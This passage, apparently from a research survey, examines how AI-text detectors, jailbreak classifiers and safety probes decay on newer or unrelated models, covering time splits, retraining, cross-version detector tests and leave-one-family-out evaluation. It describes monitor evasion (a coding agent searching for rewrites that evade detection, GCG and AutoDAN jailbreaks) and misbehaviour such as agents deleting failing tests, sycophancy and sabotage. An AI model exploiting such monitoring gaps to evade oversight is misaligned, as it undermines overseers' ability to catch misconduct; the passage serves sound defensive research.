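| Period 3 | – | – | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Period 4 | – | – | – | 0.97 |

Reading down a column shows how much newer training data would have helped. In period 3, newer data raises recall only from 0.27 to 0.31, so regular retraining would not have prevented the collapse. That period contained something unlike all the earlier data. In period 4, the oldest monitor's recall is only three points below the newest's, so ageing itself had little effect.

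Decay also differs between fields. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect malicious PDF files on four weeks of data, and it achieved an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks. The features may have been unusually durable, or ten weeks may have been too short for much to change.

### Dated jailbreaks and continuous retraining

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied a time split to prompt-attack classifiers. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month of data and then froze it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

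They then retrained the detector every week. Each week's detector labelled the following week's prompts, and those labels, including any wrong ones, became training data for the next detector. Nobody labelled prompts by hand after the first month.

| Detector | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---:|
| Trained on the first month only | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |
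| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.7% |

Retraining on the detector's own labels cut the misses from 4.2% to 0.3%, and human labels brought no further gain. In the last month alone, the frozen detector had a recall of 94.5%, while the retrained one still had 99.7%.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works well only when the data changes slowly and there are enough initial labels. If the detector labels a new attack as harmless, the next version learns the same mistake. When Piet and colleagues used one week of initial labels instead of a month, and retrained monthly, recall at a 0.3% false positive rate was 95.6%, almost the same as without retraining (95.5%). With human labels, recall stayed at 99.8%.

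Piet and colleagues also generated attacks with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that led to harmful answers, the continuously retrained detector caught only 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. A separate method caught 79% and 51%. It replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten others and checks whether a language model answers them. This method uses more computation and did worse on the ordinary jailbreaks, but it doesn't require the attack to resemble earlier ones.

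The dates in the dataset are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many or rapidly rising votes, and later added a different harmful request to each. Prompts from after the cut-off can therefore reuse templates that the detector trained on, which probably makes the measured decay smaller than it would be with only new templates. The harmless prompts come mostly from a different source, so the detector may also have learned some differences between websites. The dates are those of attacks, so the results don't show how well a monitor of model outputs would work on a new model.

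A frozen test measures how long one detector remains effective, while a test with retraining, like the weekly one, measures a whole maintenance routine, including the labelling it requires. In the Android study, labelling every app each month required 71,988 labels over two years and raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.82. Labelling only the 1% of apps the classifier was least certain about required 709 labels and raised AUT to 0.71, more than half the gain from full labelling.

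### Adapting to text without labels

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) goes further than weekly retraining. Its method, test-time adaptation, retrains a text detector on the unlabelled texts that people submit to it. The method relies on texts from the same model being similar. One essay from a new model may be hard to identify, but a hundred of them share patterns that stand out in a large batch.

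Their main version starts with texts known to be human and an unlabelled mixture of human and machine-written texts. It looks for a classifier that accepts all the known human texts and as few of the unlabelled ones as possible. If the unlabelled human texts resemble the known ones, the classifier has to accept them too, so the texts it rejects are machine-written, and this doesn't require knowing which model wrote them.

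Ren and colleagues tested this mostly on single sentences from scientific abstracts and AI rewrites of them. An ordinary detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of the text from another model, gpt-oss-120b. Detectors that adapted to unlabelled text from the new model roughly matched or outperformed those trained on labelled examples of it.

Ren and colleagues also had a coding agent search for rewriting instructions that would evade detection. Pangram's recall on whole abstracts fell from 96% to 27%, while an adapted detector caught 93.3% of the rewritten text. After three rounds of attack and retraining, the ordinary detector caught 49.2% of the text from the latest attack, and the adapted one caught 99%. But the reported balanced accuracies (the average of the recalls for the two classes) imply that Pangram flagged almost no human abstracts, whereas the adapted detector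 in the last round flagged about 10% of human sentences. The adapted detector's advantage over Pangram would be smaller if both had the same false positive rate.

Human writing changes too, which can raise false alarms even if the AI models stay the same. Ren and colleagues measured this by training detectors on abstracts from 2010 and testing them on abstracts up to 2020, so that none of the "human" text could have come from a language model. The ordinary detector's false positive rate rose from 14.1% to 26.6%. With adaptation, this time starting from known AI text, the rate rose only from 9.8% to 10.2%. A time split that uses new examples of misconduct but old harmless ones would miss this kind of decay.

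Test-time adaptation trains the detector on later data, which the first rule forbids for a frozen detector. The test is still fair if the later data are unlabeled and would have been available when the detector made its decisions. In use, the first texts from a new model arrive before there is a batch to learn from, so someone has to judge them with the old detector or wait for more texts. Adaptation would probably be harder for monitors of rare misconduct, because a batch may contain only a few real cases with little in common.

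### When newer models look easier to detect

A trend across release dates can also come from the training data. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) built a collection of English and Russian texts and trained two detectors to find the AI-written passages in documents of mixed authorship. They then compared each detector's F1 on text from each generating model with that model's release date. For one detector, F1 rose by 0.109 per year of release date across 29 models, a trend very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.00024). For the other, F1 rose by 0.045 per year, which could easily have happened by chance (*p* = 0.25).

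The first detector did better on newer models, but Tolstykh and colleagues do not conclude that newer models are easier to detect, because the oldest models in the test, such as ruGPT from 2022 and the first Llama from 2023, were small and rare in the training data. Newer ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were common in it. The detector's F1 was 0.475 on models with at most 8 billion parameters and 0.828 on the leading closed models. The score for the small models is also based on only 32 test texts, compared with 4,539 for the closed models.

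This can produce a large false trend. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.45 on any model that is rare in its training data and 0.85 on any that is common. If the rare models are three years older than the common ones, F1 appears to rise by about 0.13 per year (0.40/3), even though release date has no effect.

Tolstykh and colleagues note that a cleaner test would compare models of similar size and openness across release dates. It would also need equal numbers of training examples from each model. A strict time split sets that number to zero for every later version, but the comparison is still uneven because some later versions have close relatives in the training data and others don't. Testers can show this by reporting how much of the training data came from each later version's family. Using the same prompts for every version also helps, because a change in the tasks may otherwise look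 like a change in the models.

### Fixing the monitor before the next model exists

A retrospective time split keeps later examples out of training to stand in for future ones, but the tester usually already knows a good deal about them. Someone who tries ten detectors and publishes the one that decays least has used the later data to choose it, even if none of the detectors trained on that data. The choice of cut-off or end date can have the same effect, as the comparison between DREBIN and DeepDrebin shows.

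In a prospective test, the tester fixes the detector and the threshold before the next model is released. The tester can also record the prompts, the number of cases and the labelling rules in advance, to leave less room for later choices. After the release, reviewers label the new transcripts without seeing the monitor's scores, and the tester runs the monitor once. If someone then adjusts the threshold, the adjusted monitor must be tested on another new model. Prospective testing is slow, and each release adds only one model to the evidence.

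Ren and colleagues came close to such a test with Pangram. They found that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34.0% of the new model's abstracts as written or assisted by AI, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Its performance on GPT-5.4 rose sharply after Pangram was updated in May. A retrospective test of the updated detector would not have shown those two months of poor detection.

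However, Pangram reported a recall of 99.5% on GPT-5.4 at the time. Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ so much, but suggest that the length of the texts or their own prompt and data may be responsible. Agreeing on a set of prompts and texts before the release would have helped settle this. Even then, we couldn't tell from one model whether such a drop is typical. That would take tests on a long series of releases, such as the 23 model versions in the next section.

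## Text detectors tested on successive model versions

Nakajima and Mizuno tested text detectors on 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Every version rewrote the same 4,000 abstracts, which the journal *PNAS* published from 2009 to 2018, years before ChatGPT. Each version followed the same instructions, first reducing an abstract to a list of main points and then expanding the list into a new abstract.

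Each detector was a copy of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, fine-tuned to separate human abstracts from rewrites. An abstract and all its rewrites stayed on the same side of the split. Nakajima and Mizuno also converted dashes, quotation marks and similar details to one plain style in every text, because publishing software had already simplified them in the human abstracts and a detector could have used the difference as a shortcut. Every detector trained on 3,164 human abstracts and 3,164 rewrites, however many model versions produced the rewrites. Each detector's threshold flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts.

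### Four ways to maintain a detector

For each version, Nakajima and Mizuno compared detectors trained on four kinds of data. The third row of the table shows a time split, which covers 20 versions because the first version from each vendor has no predecessor to train on.

| Rewrites in the training data | Recall on the tested version |
|---|---|
| The tested version only | Median of 99.9% |
| The tested version and the vendor's earlier ones | Median of 99.3% |
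| The vendor's earlier versions only | Above 85% for 18 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| The vendor's first version only, never updated | Varies widely: at most 0.6% on GPT-5 and later for a GPT-4 detector, but 86% on Qwen3.8 for a Qwen2.5 detector |

In the time split, recall was high for most versions (a median of 95.4% for the 18) but collapsed for two, rather than declining steadily with each release. The two were GPT-5, the first version of a new generation from OpenAI, and Muse-Glimmer, the first openly downloadable model in Meta's Muse family. Meta's three earlier versions in the study were all Llama models. Detectors trained on the first two caught 99.2% of the rewrites by the third, Llama 4 Maverick, but those trained on all three caught almost none by Muse-Glimmer.

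A major technical change would not have reliably predicted a collapse in recall. Llama 4 and Qwen3 both used different architectures from their predecessors, yet recall on Qwen3 was 94.7%. The median recall over all 20 versions would hide the two collapses because it would still be above 85%.

The detectors recovered quickly once they were trained on examples from a newer version. A detector whose training data included GPT-5 had 85.5% recall on GPT-5.1, the next version. A detector without updates did not recover (0.6% for GPT-4). The Qwen2.5 detector worked well on a version released almost two years later, so age alone is a poor guide to when a detector needs retraining.

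Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the time split with other thresholds, a detector that uses only word frequencies, and two simpler instructions for rewriting. The last three rows of the next table come from runs on about an eighth as many abstracts. One of these runs used the original instructions for comparison.

| Version of the test | Recall on GPT-5 | Recall on Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main test | 26.6% | 3.8% |
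| Threshold at a 5% false positive rate | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Threshold at a 0.5% false positive rate | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| Word-frequency detector | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Original instructions, fewer abstracts | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| "Rewrite in an academic language", fewer abstracts | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| "Improve the clarity and coherence", fewer abstracts | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The collapses occurred every time. Allowing five times as many false positives more than doubled recall on GPT-5, so part of the problem there was a threshold that no longer suited the scores. The same change raised recall on Muse-Glimmer only to 14%. Most of its rewrites scored below the top 5% of human abstracts, so a small adjustment to the threshold would not have recovered them.

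The test also covers only one journal, one language and the rewriting of whole abstracts, and it leaves out Anthropic's and Google's models. Its human abstracts all come from the same ten years, so it can't measure whether changes in human writing would raise the false positive rate.

### Which versions resemble each other

To find out when detectors transfer between versions, Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each version alone and measured its recall on all 23. Transfer depended more on generation than on vendor. A detector trained on GPT-4o from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same month. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, although both are OpenAI models.

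Detectors trained on newer versions also failed on older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among the 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor with different release dates, the detector trained on the earlier version caught less than half of the later one's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the later version caught less than half of the earlier one's in 41. Replacing old training data with new could therefore make a detector miss text it used to catch, which matters because older models remain in use after their successors appear.

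One possible explanation is vocabulary. For each version, Nakajima and Mizuno pooled the rewrites and calculated how often each word occurred. They then compared versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical word frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of frequencies and *M* is their average, the divergence is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*), where *D*(*P*, *M*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w*) log<sub>2</sub>[ *P*(*w*) / *M*(*w*) ].

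Suppose two models use only two words, "show" and "reveal". The first model uses "show" 80% of the time and the second uses it 20% of the time. The average of the two models is 50% for each word, and each half of the formula contributes about 0.14, so the divergence is about 0.28.

Across the 253 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between this distance and recall (averaged over both directions) was −0.85. The pairs aren't independent, because each version appears in 22 of them, so Nakajima and Mizuno tested the correlation by shuffling the version labels 10,000 times. No shuffle produced a correlation as strong. The correlation was still −0.80 after they allowed for the time between releases, differences in length and whether the vendors differed.

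Measuring how far a new version's vocabulary is from that of its nearest predecessor at the same vendor could give an early warning, since it takes only a sample of the new version's text and no detector. The distance was largest for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that caused collapses. But the distances were calculated after the results were known, and nobody had set in advance a distance that should trigger retraining. With only two collapses, any such cut-off would be very uncertain.

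The correlation also doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, because sentence structure or the order of ideas may have changed at the same releases. The collapse of the word-frequency detector is evidence that word use changed enough to defeat a detector that relies on it alone, but it doesn't establish which features RoBERTa relied on.

### Covering every version at once

A user who has rewrites from all 23 versions could run 23 specialised detectors and flag a text when any of them flags it. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99<sup>23</sup>, or 20.6%. The measured rate was lower because the detectors often flagged the same human abstracts, but it was still 11.9%, or about one human abstract in eight.

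Nakajima and Mizuno compared it with a single pooled detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions. They also recalibrated the 23 detectors as one system by converting each detector's score to a percentile among human-written abstracts, taking the highest of the 23 percentiles as the text's score, and setting one threshold for that score.

| System covering all 23 versions | Human abstracts flagged | Median recall | Recall on Muse-Glimmer |
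|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| 23 detectors with one shared threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

The pooled detector missed 33.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, although its training data included some. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed only 2.6%, so training on more versions made Muse-Glimmer rewrites harder to detect. The 23 detectors with a shared threshold did better than the pooled detector at a nearly equal false positive rate, but they require running 23 detectors instead of one.

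Separate detectors for each version may also work better than a pooled detector on a version that none of them has trained on. Before Muse-Glimmer joined the training data, the 22 detectors for other versions missed 17.8% of its rewrites when each used its own threshold, while a single detector trained on pooled data from the same 22 versions missed more than half. This comparison favors the separate detectors, which by then had a false positive rate of roughly 11%.

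More training data did not solve the pooled detector's problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained it on every available rewrite instead of one per abstract, it missed an average of 37.9% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. The result also became unstable, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% across ten random splits. They trained 230 pooled detectors this way, on between 1 and 23 versions each, and 22 of them missed most of the rewrites from a typical version in their own training data. These 22 still flagged about 1.2% of human abstracts, almost the same as the others, so checking only the false positive rate would not have revealed the failure.

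### A commercial detector's misses

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites from each model version to Pangram, the commercial detector used by NeurIPS. They tested detector version 3.3.2, which Pangram retired on 30 September 2026, and counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate on rewrites ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

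These misses did not follow release date; their rank correlation with it was 0.25, which could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.25). GPT-5 was the easiest version for Pangram to detect, although it had caused one of the two collapses in the time split, so how hard a version is to detect depends on the detector as well as the version. Pangram does not disclose which models' text it was trained on, and that text may well have included GPT-5's, so its results can't be read as a time split.

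The share missed also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. A test on abstracts from one field could give a misleading estimate for another, even with the same detector and models.

Pangram's threshold was much stricter than the 1% used for the other detectors, which probably explains some of its misses. Even at 1%, four public detectors used without further training missed more than two thirds of the rewrites from every version.

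### Smaller changes between versions

*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 model versions in seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and Llama. The texts were news, stories, medical answers, social media posts and peer reviews, with 150 human-written and 150 machine-written texts for each version and type of text. Most of the detectors were ready-made and built for earlier models.

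Fast-DetectGPT, which compares how predictable a text is to a language model with how predictable alternative wordings would be, had the largest fall in AUROC between successive releases. Its AUROC was 0.91 on text from Claude 3 Haiku and 0.65 on text from Claude 3.5 Haiku, released seven months later. On peer reviews alone, it fell from 0.94 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Another detector, RADAR, fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 on the same two models. Newer versions were not always harder to detect, as Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.80 on Qwen1.5 to 0.83 on Qwen2.5.

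Yu and colleagues summarise such changes with a score called Evolving Model Generalization (EMG). If μ is the average change in AUROC from a reference version and σ is the standard deviation of those changes, then

EMG = 100 × μ / (σ + 1).

The EMG is close to the average change in percentage points because the 1 in its denominator is much larger than a typical σ. For Fast-DetectGPT on Claude Sonnet, AUROC rose by 0.7 points after one update and was 9.4 points below the reference after the next. The EMG was −4.1, which is not close to either change.

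They also tried adding text from the first version of a family to a detector's training data. This raised AUROC by about 5 points on later GPT-4 versions but by only about 1 point on later GPT-4o versions. They recommend this to reduce retraining, which is reasonable for minor updates. However, the benchmark ends before GPT-5, on which Nakajima and Mizuno's detector, trained only on GPT-4, failed almost completely. The test sets are also too small for a strict threshold, because 1% of 150 human texts is one or two texts.

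David's master's thesis, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), measured recall at a 1% false positive rate instead. David generated academic writing and stories with four OpenAI and four Anthropic models, and news articles with only the OpenAI models, then trained a RoBERTa detector on each model's text. The table gives the mean recall for the OpenAI models over ten training runs.

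| Detector trained on | Recall on GPT-3.5 | Recall on GPT-4o | Recall on GPT-4.1 | Recall on o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

In the first row, the GPT-3.5 detector's recall falls from 97% to 22% as the models get newer. Release date can't explain all of this decline, because GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in the same month and the detector caught 57% of the text from one and 22% from the other. Four models over two years are also too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a few sudden drops.

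David concludes that detectors trained on newer models usually transfer better to older ones than the reverse. The OpenAI results fit this, since the o4-mini detector caught 56% of GPT-3.5's text and the GPT-3.5 detector caught only 22% of o4-mini's. But the detector trained on Anthropic's oldest model, Claude 3 Opus, caught 58% of the text from its newest, Claude 4 Sonnet, while the Claude 4 Sonnet detector caught 48% of Claude 3 Opus's text. The Anthropic result and the failures in both directions in the larger matrix are good reasons to test updated detectors on old models too.

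The thesis also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can be useless in practice. Binoculars, which compares how well two similar language models predict a text, had an AUROC of 0.97 on news articles by GPT-4o but caught only 1% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The machine-written articles mostly scored higher than the human ones, but hardly any scored higher than the highest-scoring 1% of human articles. *EvoBench* reports only AUROC, so some of the detectors that look stable in it could have very low recall at a threshold strict enough to use.

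To reach a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, David trained a larger detector on text from all eight models and set its threshold using a large pool of human text. The false positive rate stayed on target in all three training runs, but recall on GPT-4o's text was 7.7%, 16.4% and 90.0%, even though GPT-4o was in the training data. As with the failed pooled detectors, meeting the false positive target on human text did not show that a detector still caught machine-written text. David suggests that more training data and longer texts would make the results more stable.

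### Frontier models as detectors

A prompted language model needs no examples from each new version, so it might avoid these failures. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a single document and asked them to judge who wrote it and who came up with the ideas. The models had no web access, tools or sample texts. The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets.

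Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% to 99% of documents written entirely by AI, about the same as Pangram 4.1, which detected 97%. They wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 9,687 human documents. This ability is recent, since on a smaller sample GPT-4o correctly judged who wrote the text 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The same three models caught only 81% to 83% of documents with human ideas and AI prose, the closest case to the rewritten *PNAS* abstracts. Some of the misses may not matter much, since the datasets count a text as AI prose after even a light edit, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues did not test the three models on rewrites by successive model versions, so their figures can't be compared directly with the time split.

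The prompted models also used some shortcuts. In 9.5% of its explanations for human documents, Opus 5.5 argued from a date in the text that the document was older than language models. This reasoning can mislead it when AI has rewritten an old text. On documents with human ideas and AI prose, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it used this argument. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four verdicts of each kind, so the dates rarely seem to have determined the verdict.

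Public datasets may have been in the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues also used their 1,000 news articles published after every detector's release. The prompted models agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93% to 98% of these articles. Of the articles that Pangram labelled human-written, the models labelled 0.5% to 5% as AI-written.

These figures measure agreement with Pangram rather than accuracy, because nobody independently established who wrote the articles. Pangram labelled 812 of them human, so a detector that called everything human would have agreed with it about 81% of the time. If Pangram is right about 90% of the articles and another detector agrees with it on 95%, the other detector's accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if every disagreement is its own mistake, to 95%, if every disagreement corrects one of Pangram's. Agreement also hides shared mistakes. If both detectors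 miss a new model's writing, they will agree that its articles are human. One of the study's authors works at Pangram Labs, which is another reason to want independent labels.

Two other tests in the study are more informative about later text. On 200 stories published or generated after the detectors' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. When Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text, it also named the right company almost every time for two models released after it, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. This suggests Opus 5.5 can recognise a company's style in a later version. However, both models came out within a month of Opus 5.5, and their styles may have changed less than Muse-Glimmer's did.

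### How far this applies to safety monitors

These studies tested text detectors, not safety monitors. They show that a detector can work on several successive releases and then fail on the next, so a good record on past versions does not guarantee a good result on a new one. They do not show how often safety monitors fail this way, because detecting misconduct differs from detecting authorship.

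The text results could make monitors for cheating in code look either less or more reliable on new models than they are. A text detector is supposed to respond to style, while a monitor for cheating is supposed to respond to what an agent did. Deleting a failing test is the same act whatever words the agent uses to describe it, so a monitor that reads actions may be less sensitive to a change in vocabulary. But newer agents may also cheat in new ways, whereas the task in the *PNAS* test stayed the same for all 23 versions.

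A new model release also affects false alarms differently for text detectors and agent monitors. A text detector's harmless cases are human texts, which the release does not change, whereas an agent monitor's harmless cases are the new model's own ordinary transcripts. If that model writes longer plans or uses unfamiliar tools, the monitor's false positive rate may change along with its recall, and calibration on the old model's transcripts would not reveal this.

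Retraining would also be much harder. Nakajima and Mizuno restored recall on GPT-5 to nearly 100% with about 3,000 of its rewrites, and they knew every label was correct because they had requested the rewrites themselves. A team monitoring for deception or sabotage can't request 3,000 genuine examples from a newly released model. It could instruct the model to misbehave, but the monitor might then learn to recognise instructed misbehaviour and still miss genuine cases.

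Vocabulary distance would be easier to try, because it needs no examples of misconduct. A team could give the old and new models the same ordinary tasks and compare the vocabulary in their transcripts on the day of release. Before relying on the result, the team would need to check over several releases that the distance predicts how much misconduct the monitor misses, as it predicted how many rewrites the text detectors missed.

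## Leaving one model family out

A monitor may have to work on models from a developer missing from its training data, for example when a company changes supplier. Leave-one-family-out testing estimates how well the monitor would do.

Families misbehave at different rates, so a monitor can partly predict the label by recognising which family wrote the text. Testing on a single held-out family also removes this shortcut. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 290,460 answers to everyday questions from 17 models in five families. It labelled an answer sycophantic if the model reversed its usual opinion after the user stated the opposite preference. The Mistral models did this 40% of the time and the Gemini models 11%. On equal numbers of answers from these two families, a detector that gave every Mistral answer one score and every Gemini answer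 a lower one would have an AUROC of 0.69, although it had learned nothing about sycophancy. On answers from only one family, its AUROC would be 0.5, because every answer would get the same score.

### Running the test

With data from five families, the procedure is as follows:

1. Group the model versions into families and set one family aside, including its transcripts, activations and labels.
2. Choose the monitor's settings with the other four families. For each candidate setting, train on three of them, test on the fourth, and rotate.
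3. Set the threshold on harmless cases from the same four families, scoring each family with a monitor that did not train on it.
4. Train the final monitor on all four families and test it once on the family set aside.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for each of the other families.

With six candidate settings, step 2 takes 24 training runs and step 4 takes one, so the full test takes 5 × 25 = 125 runs. That is easy for linear probes but takes a lot of compute for guard models. Each family also needs both misconduct and harmless cases. If all the misconduct came from one model, setting its family aside would leave no misconduct to train the monitor on.

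Step 2 is called nested selection. A random split would take less work, but it favours settings that suit familiar models. Alpman and Altun tuned a logistic probe by cross-validation on one model and then moved it to another, where its AUROC was 0.91 on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the two classes' average activations and has nothing to tune, reached 0.97. They attribute the gap to cross-validation on the first model, which chose too weak a penalty on large weights and so made the tuned probe rely on details peculiar to that model.

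Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a probe without using results from the held-out model. They train one probe on each available model, test it on the other available models, and apply the probe with the best average to the held-out model. For probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem, this raised the mean AUROC on the held-out model from 0.752 to 0.780.

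The report should give the result for each family and show the worst beside the mean. In one of Bakker and Louizos's tests, on questions that invite common misconceptions, probes transferred from other models had a mean AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.891 for probes trained on the model itself. Most of the loss came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on which every transferred probe was close to chance.

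A probe can do worse on the next family than on any family tested so far. The mean of 0.780 in the maths test came from four models from different families. When Bakker and Louizos added OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from a fifth family, the AUROC for that model was 0.524. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so its activations contained the information, but not in a form that the imported probe could use.

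Some papers use "leave-one-family-out" for a different test. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* leaves out a family of datasets, which doesn't test a monitor on an unfamiliar model.

### Deciding which models are related

Company names are a poor guide to model families because, as Ritch (2026) points out in *Spanner*, most open models are built from other open models. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B is, according to its documentation, based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. Grouping by company would put these closely related models in three different families. A benchmark for tracing model ancestry listed a different parent for the NVIDIA model, which Ritch believes is an error.

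In an invented example, four companies each supply one model, but company B fine-tuned its model from A's, and company D fine-tuned its model from C's. A monitor catches 90% of a model's misconduct if its training data included a relative of that model, and 50% otherwise.

| Grouping | Models left out | Models in training | Recall |
|---|---|---|---:|
| By company | A | B, C, D | 90% |
| By company | B | A, C, D | 90% |
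| By company | C | A, B, D | 90% |
| By company | D | A, B, C | 90% |
| By lineage | A, B | C, D | 50% |
| By lineage | C, D | A, B | 50% |

Grouping models by company gives a catch rate of 90% for both the mean and the worst family, so reporting the worst result would not reveal the leak. The monitor would catch only 50% on a model with no relatives in the training data.

Models can be related in several ways. A developer can make a new model by fine-tuning an existing model's weights, pruning them (removing parts of the network) or merging them with another model's weights, often by averaging. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, which can pass on behaviors without copying any weights.

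Ritch's method, Spanner, looks for weights shared between two models. It describes each layer by its effect on the tokens that both models have in common, then expresses the difference between the models as an angle, which is 0 for identical models and close to π/2 (1.57) for unrelated ones. An equal merge of two versions of Qwen3-1.7B was about 0.14 from each parent. On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, Spanner separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.991.

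However, a large angle does not prove that two models are independent. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training it for a long time by distillation, and the angle between them is 1.565. Two training runs of Pythia-410M started from the same weights and used nearly the same data, but the angle between the resulting models is 1.55. Related models like these could still write alike despite the large angle between them.

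Comparing outputs can catch some of these cases, and it also works for commercial models whose weights are secret. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a test that measures how similar two models' next-token predictions are and compares the result with the similarity between models known to be unrelated. Ritch objects that output-based methods confuse imitation with descent. That is a serious fault when tracing a model's ancestry, but much less serious when dividing test data, because imitation and descent can both leak information.

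A safe rule is to link two model versions if one descends from the other, contains some of its weights or was trained on its outputs, and to treat all versions connected by these links as one family. Checking only each model's immediate parent can miss more distant relatives. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) collected 455 small models with documented ancestry, and some chains of descent were three steps long. If one merged model connects two otherwise separate families, the tester can drop that model instead of combining the families. When the ancestry is uncertain, the tester can report results for both a narrow and a broad grouping.

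### Three claims that papers call transfer

Papers use "transfer" for three different results:

| What happens | What a new model requires | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| An existing monitor reads text from another model | Only the new model's text | The failure looks similar in both models' text |
| Someone maps a probe's direction into another model | Unlabelled texts, run through both models | Both models represent the property in a similar way |
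| Someone repeats the training recipe on another model | New activations, usually with labels, and a new probe | The method works again, though the old probe may not |

### Reading another model's text

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The five models they used were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check each name or date, and its verdicts were used as the labels. Each probe combined a linear classifier with small trainable changes to the model it was attached to.

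In the transfer test, each model's probe was trained on that model's own answers, then applied to answers by the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. Training the Mistral probe on answers by Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own changed its AUROC by at most 0.02.

This is good evidence that invented facts look similar across these models. Whether a citation exists doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so the labels mean the same thing for every model. But Claude produced all the labels, and it agreed with a human checker on 84% of 50 examples, so a probe could also learn Claude's mistakes and repeat them on other models.

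The paper's main results, such as an AUROC of 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B, come from a different experiment, in which Obeso and colleagues trained the Llama probes on answers from all five models, so no family was left out. The transfer test covers four families, because two of the models are Llamas. All five models came out between June 2024 and January 2025, so the test doesn't show how the probes would do on a later generation. Every probe also did worse on answers from larger models than on answers from smaller ones, which could be a problem as models become more capable.

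Sycophancy detection transferred less well to new models in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Their detectors, which read only the answer, did much worse on models absent from their training data than on models included in it. An answer counts as sycophantic only if the model would otherwise have given the opposite opinion, and the answer alone doesn't show that.

### Mapping a probe into another model

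A probe's weights usually mean nothing inside an unrelated model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activation vectors of the same length, so a probe for one will run on the other, but when Bakker and Louizos tried this it performed at chance. Their solution is to choose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by how far its activations are from those of each anchor. For activation vectors *u* and *v*, the distance is the angle

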